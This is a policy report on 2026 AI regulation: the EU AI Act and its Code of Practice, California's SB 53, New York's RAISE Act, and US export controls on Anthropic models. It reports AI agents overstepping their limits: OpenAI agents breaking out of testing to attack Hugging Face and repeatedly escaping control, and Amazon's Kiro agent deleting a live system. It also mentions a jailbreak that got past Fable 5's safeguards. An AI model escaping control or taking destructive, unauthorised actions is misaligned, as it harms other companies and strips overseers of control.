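The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. The Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models fall under these rules, but it doesn't specify what level of ability requires stronger safeguards or which tools a model may have. Most large developers have agreed to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they settle those questions by writing their own thresholds.

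### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability threshold is relative, so it rises as the best models improve.

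Because such a comparison is hard to make, the Act relies on a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, added up across all of a model's training. A developer that trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and later adds 5 × 10²⁴ more has crossed the threshold, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

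The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in this designation. In principle, then, a model's use of tools can bring it under the strictest rules even if it was trained with too little computation to fall under them otherwise.

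Those who drafted the Code's safety chapter doubted the 10²⁵ threshold because of estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it quick to contest. The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

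### Duties, dates and fines

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four additional duties. It must test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from any of these duties.

| Date | What applies |
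|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers that release new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk AI systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems built into regulated products |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the Act. The models at the centre of the 2026 disputes, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not get this extra time.

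*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective order. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

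The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost more than a fine. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

### From risk tiers to release

The Act describes the four duties only briefly. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands them into ten detailed commitments.

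The developer first writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats these frameworks as the companies' existing scaling and preparedness policies under a new name. The developer must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

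Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out cyberattacks, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For each risk, the developer defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which safeguards each tier requires. It must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached.

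The developer then adds a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people bypass. The Code does not specify the size of this margin. Suppose a developer sets a tier that begins at completing 50% of a set of simulated attacks, and its new model completes 42%. If users got the developer's earlier models to score 10 points higher than its testers did, a sensible margin would put the new model in the tier.

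Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers the developer is worried about would, and must give the model tools equivalent to those it will have in use. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified testers and found none. Under its looser Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises outside tests only when it considers them warranted.

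The Code is less demanding on security. Developers must protect their weights against insiders and non-state attackers. It describes the latter as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It requires protection against hostile states only if the developer expects them to attack.

The developer puts the results in a Model Report, along with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The samples let the AI Office judge for itself what the model did instead of relying on scores alone.

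The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but doesn't have to wait for approval. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer promptly sends an interim version explaining why it is going ahead. Europeans could therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results.

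### When the risk is unacceptable

Under the Code, a developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. One of the Code's example safeguards is limiting access to vetted users, so releases like Project Glasswing and Daybreak Blue fit its approach.

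This is close to the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 and dropped in 2026. The Code has no exception for a developer whose rivals do not pause, but the developer decides what is acceptable. The AI Office can question that decision and, if necessary, use its powers under the Act.

### New tools for a released model

The Code names tools, autonomy and human oversight as possible sources of systemic risk. Its list of abilities includes operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading oversight, using tools and controlling physical systems. A separate list covers the model's circumstances, including access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure, and the "level of human oversight". Developers must consider these factors when they identify risks, but the Code doesn't set limits on them, forbid any tool or require a person to approve any type of action.

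Giving a released model new tools can require a fresh assessment. The developer must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined", and the Code lists "access to additional tools" as one example of a change that could do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the full assessment before offering the new version, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

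Suppose a developer released a model with web search and now wants to let it control laboratory equipment. If the combination could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to reassess the model first. If the developer judges that the change makes no material difference, it can go ahead. If the model is one of its most capable, the developer would normally still have to send the AI Office an updated report within six months of the last one.

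A coding assistant that gained the power to empty its user's account would probably not trigger a reassessment under the Code of Practice. The loss would be serious for the user, but the Code covers harm on a scale that affects the public or the EU market as a whole.

Tools that customers add are harder to deal with. A material change in how people use a model or build it into other products is also grounds for an update, but the developer has to find out about the change first. A customer who adds a tool normally doesn't take over the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and connecting a model to a payment service uses none. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025)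 notes that this test does not apply to the original developer.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. A system counts as high-risk because of its intended use, such as in the administration of justice or school admissions, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The classification does not depend on the underlying model's capabilities. An agent that ranks university applicants could be high-risk, while an agent that uses the same model to order office supplies would not be. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that agents are not necessarily high-risk.

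For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's autonomy and risk, including a way to stop the system. A company may therefore have to limit an agent's permissions by making it wait for approval or by blocking some actions entirely.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that a stop button is little use when an agent acts faster than people can follow and its actions can't be undone. It describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have restored the system. The law firm Bristows warns that busy teams approve requests without checking them carefully. Both objections are good reasons to limit an agent's permissions in advance. The technical standards for Article 14, which were still unfinished in May 2026,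 could require such limits.

In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies time to deal with agents, but until the rules apply, the Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't limit what an agent may do.

National authorities will enforce much of this, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

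### Who writes the threshold

Covered developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate. Signing mainly gives a developer a simpler and more predictable way to demonstrate compliance, though it is not conclusive proof. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

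Legislators set the compute threshold for who must assess systemic risk, but the developer sets the capability threshold that determines what happens to a particular model. For instance, the top tier for hacking in OpenAI's compliance document closely follows the company's earlier definition of "Critical".

The Code lets companies update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and it doesn't forbid an update shortly before a release. CSET acknowledges that companies choose how much risk to accept, but argues that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release is approaching, because they have to set the criteria beforehand. That is true only if a company leaves its framework alone. The AI Office's oversight is a better protection, because it sees each version and can ask for the reasons. A company that raised a tier just as its new model was about to reach it would have to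 explain itself to a regulator, which no company had to do under a purely voluntary policy.

The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk that the developer's own tiers treat as acceptable. It has not publicly done so, and nobody yet knows how far the courts would support it. Its guidelines on these duties are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

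### Signatories and first enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The trade news site PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All of these companies, whether or not they signed, must still obey the Act if they offer covered models in the EU.

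The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal discussions the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

It first used those powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data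 or taken part in the informal discussions.

On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 describes these replies as about safety and security, so the two accounts differ on what most of the companies had to answer. A request does not mean a company has broken the law. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine or ordered the withdrawal of a model under these rules.

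The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's drafters had asked for. This channel could be important because a regulator that relies on companies' own reports needs some way to learn what they leave out.

### Can the AI Office keep up?

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Code gives a signatory up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A company can therefore publish the news before it tells the regulator and still meet the deadline, which seems a poor arrangement when the attack may still be under way.

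Staffing is a more basic problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. The office can also draw on 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Outside advisers can help interpret a difficult test, but they cannot replace permanent staff who read every Model Report and run their own evaluations.

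Gardhouse and colleagues make the broader criticism that the Act treats AI as a finished product with a stable level of risk and a clear division of responsibility, while an agent's behaviour depends on tools and data that several companies may supply. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Code tells developers to consider foreseeable uses of their models in agents without explaining how far they have to look. The Code also lists conflict and collusion between AI systems as risks, but gives no guidance on who should prevent harm that arises only when several agents interact.

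The Commission replies that the Act's definitions already cover agents, though it calls its thinking on them preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in October that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that the rules cover a model's whole life. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that existing law addresses the risks of agents in principle but needs closer analysis in practice.

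The Code's reassessment rule partly addresses the criticism, since a developer can't rely indefinitely on tests it ran before release. But when a customer connects a model to something dangerous, the AI Office will probably hear about it only after something has gone wrong.

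## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, but the state doesn't decide which abilities are too dangerous to release. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a dedicated regulator.

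### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry.

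A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own precautions, and the state would check what they said about them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

SB 53 lost much of its verification before it became law. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require any. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Wiener has predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

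### Who and what the law covers

The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training one. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a framework, so a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model without writing one.

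The framework must address catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
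- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. It also seems to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step, because the second item covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. Yet one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview was that it could help human attackers.

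### Thresholds that the company writes

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including security for unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the company's response to incidents. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe the safeguards the company applies as a result, and how the company reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

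Suppose a company writes that it will release any model able to complete half of a set of simulated cyberattacks only to vetted users. If a new model completes 60% and the company releases it to everyone, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. If the company had set the threshold at 90%, the same release would have been within the rules, and the state couldn't penalise the company under SB 53 merely for choosing a high threshold.

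The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The public might therefore not learn that a company has relaxed a threshold until the model concerned is already on sale.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, no later than its release. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may put all this in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

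### Incidents and internal use

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals the weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

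It isn't clear that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face qualifies. There are no reports that it injured anyone or did close to $1 billion in damage, so it would have to fit the fourth category, which requires deception. Breaking out of a test environment through a software flaw is not obviously deception. A developer therefore may not have to tell the state when its model attacks another company.

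SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual anonymised report on incidents.

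### Whistleblowers and penalties

A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

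SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

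The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and publish basic information about their models. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $30 billion does so in about 18 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, rises with revenue.

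### OpenAI's legal version of its policy

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 says it is the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It overlaps with the voluntary Preparedness Framework but differs from it in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident |
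| Models | No dependence on a legal compute threshold | Models covered by SB 53 or the EU's systemic-risk rules |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each danger except manipulation, which has none yet |
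| Response to the top hacking level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but no specified halt in development |

The legal document's definition of catastrophic risk includes much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework's, with dozens of times fewer deaths and hundreds of times less damage. But its upper two tiers for hacking and biology closely follow the framework's High and Critical levels. These thresholds may be too loose for an incident that kills 50 people, unless they were stricter than the framework needed for one that kills thousands. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently but doesn't explain why the thresholds barely changed.

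The middle tier of the loss-of-control scale describes a model that can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises to halt development at Critical, but the document OpenAI has designated under SB 53 does not include that promise. When GPT-6 Astra approached that level in August, OpenAI paused only part of the work. Even if this broke the Preparedness Framework, it would be hard to penalise as a breach of the designated document. SB 53 could still apply to the voluntary policy, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

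Anthropic likewise keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation lets a company experiment with its own policy without risking a penalty for each mistake, and also lets it put its most ambitious promises in that policy, where the state can't easily enforce them.

### The RAISE Act as amended

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill covered developers based on how much they spent on computation. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to replace this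 with the $500 million revenue test and to lower the penalties. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The final Act copies most of SB 53, including the compute threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten topics. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law on the following points.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
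| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
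| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | For covered employees | None in the Act |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had included both whistleblower protection and outside audits.

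New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't require the regulator to judge whether a model is safe.

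The new office's rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. It can write regulations to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks directly. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's main definitions, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated High for hacking, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026) and said it had clarified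 it in the model's safety report. The California attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. By early December, it had not announced a penalty under SB 53.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

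Older laws offer the state more remedies than SB 53, which provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework. In a suit under those laws, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

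The dispute also shows how little the state can verify by itself. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and according to the complaint, the company responded to his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to disclose evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

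Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work, and call it a critical first step. But they conclude that California must build more capacity to evaluate models, ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider it unsettled how detailed a framework has to be. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, but the weaknesses the study identifies are visible in the law's text.

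### Do these laws reward vague promises?

The attorney general can enforce a precise published threshold much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so the law may penalise the more careful company and spare the vaguer one. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI defended itself partly by citing the ambiguity of its own wording. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it.

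OpenAI's legal framework contains clearer examples of statements that address a required topic but that the company could hardly break. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, and OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

Defenders answer that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this quickly. The pace of change is a good argument against writing a particular threshold into law, but it doesn't justify letting companies leave their own thresholds vague. A state could require companies to set measurable thresholds, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

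Even a vague framework is better than none. Before 2026, a company could quietly drop its policy or never publish one, and several hadn't published one despite the Seoul commitments. A large developer must now publicly address all ten topics and justify any material change. This makes it easier to compare companies and embarrass those with the weakest frameworks, though it doesn't stop them from releasing a model.

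New York has gone slightly further. A regulator could argue that "may solicit" does not describe "in detail" how a company handles outside assessment, and the new office could say in its rules what counts as enough detail. The Act hasn't taken effect, so we don't yet know whether the office will press companies that hard.

### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In the order, he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Bonta had already opposed three federal attempts to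 prevent states from regulating AI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. So far the differences are small, because New York aligned its law with California's and Illinois has since enacted a similar one. Wiener has called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. He would welcome SB 53 as the national standard, but Americans for Responsible Innovation would not, because a federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would also lack verification.

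SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of under SB 53.

A court could also undermine these laws without any action by Congress. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and forces it to give up trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could nullify other transparency laws. The trade secrets argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact such information, but SB 53 still compels them to publish a framework and explain any changes to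 it.

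## United States federal control of model releases in 2026

The Trump administration opposed state AI laws as a burden on American companies, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and got OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law on state AI laws or model releases. The administration's main policy, Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities, but the order to Anthropic relied on export-control law, which is binding.

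### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for examining models before release.

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability reaches a threshold, which the order leaves the agencies to set using the test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already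 the government's main tester of unreleased models.

The test covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help design a new pathogen, or one that tended to exceed its instructions, unless that model was also highly capable at hacking.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, not before public release as many summaries say. The order does not limit how long partners may have a model before the public does. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might wait until November or later.

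An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. White House adviser David Sacks, quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, called the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports. Section 5 also creates no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue if a review lasted longer than 30 days.

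### The export-control order of 12 June

In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners three days earlier. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

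The order allowed Americans to keep using both models but covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, the company disabled the models for everyone.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic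 had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results are good evidence that the reported incident was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, though the government has published nothing to contradict it.

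Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Either CAISI reached a more worrying conclusion in June, or Commerce based the order on something else.

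### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell a single company privately that it needs a license. Kessler explained that these letters, unlike license applications, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality and named no military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

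Even if the models count as controlled technology, the government still has to show that giving someone access to them is an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

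Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though it takes a lot of work, and the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The *Review* concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

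Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether using a model counts as an export. If they ruled that it does not, the Commerce Department would lose much of its power to restrict models that run on a company's own servers, though it could probably still control the weights.

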